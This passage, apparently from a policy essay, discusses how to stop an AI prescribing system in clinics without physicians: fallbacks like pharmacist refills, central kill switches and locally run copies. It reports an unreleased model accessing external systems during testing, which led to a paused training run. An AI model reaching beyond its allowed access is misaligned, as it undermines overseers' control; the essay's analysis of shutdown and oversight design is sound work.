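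People hesitate to stop a system that others depend on. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run in August 2026 after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause was expensive for OpenAI, but it didn't interrupt any patient's medication. If a clinic with no physicians stops its only prescriber, some patients will run out of blood pressure pills, and patients on buprenorphine may go into withdrawal. The clinic therefore needs a fallback before it needs a way to stop the prescriber quickly. Pharmacists' emergency refills, which Utah already allows, could cover many renewals for about a month.

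A central switch can also fail. If it stops all the copies whenever it breaks, as in Control Room, every clinic would lose the system at once. Stopping every copy is the right choice for research models, whose output can wait, but a prescribing system would do better to fall back on physicians' approval or a previous version that has passed its tests.

Finally, a developer can stop only the copies it controls. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has to switch it off itself. This makes L longer, so a regulator could set a lower cap.
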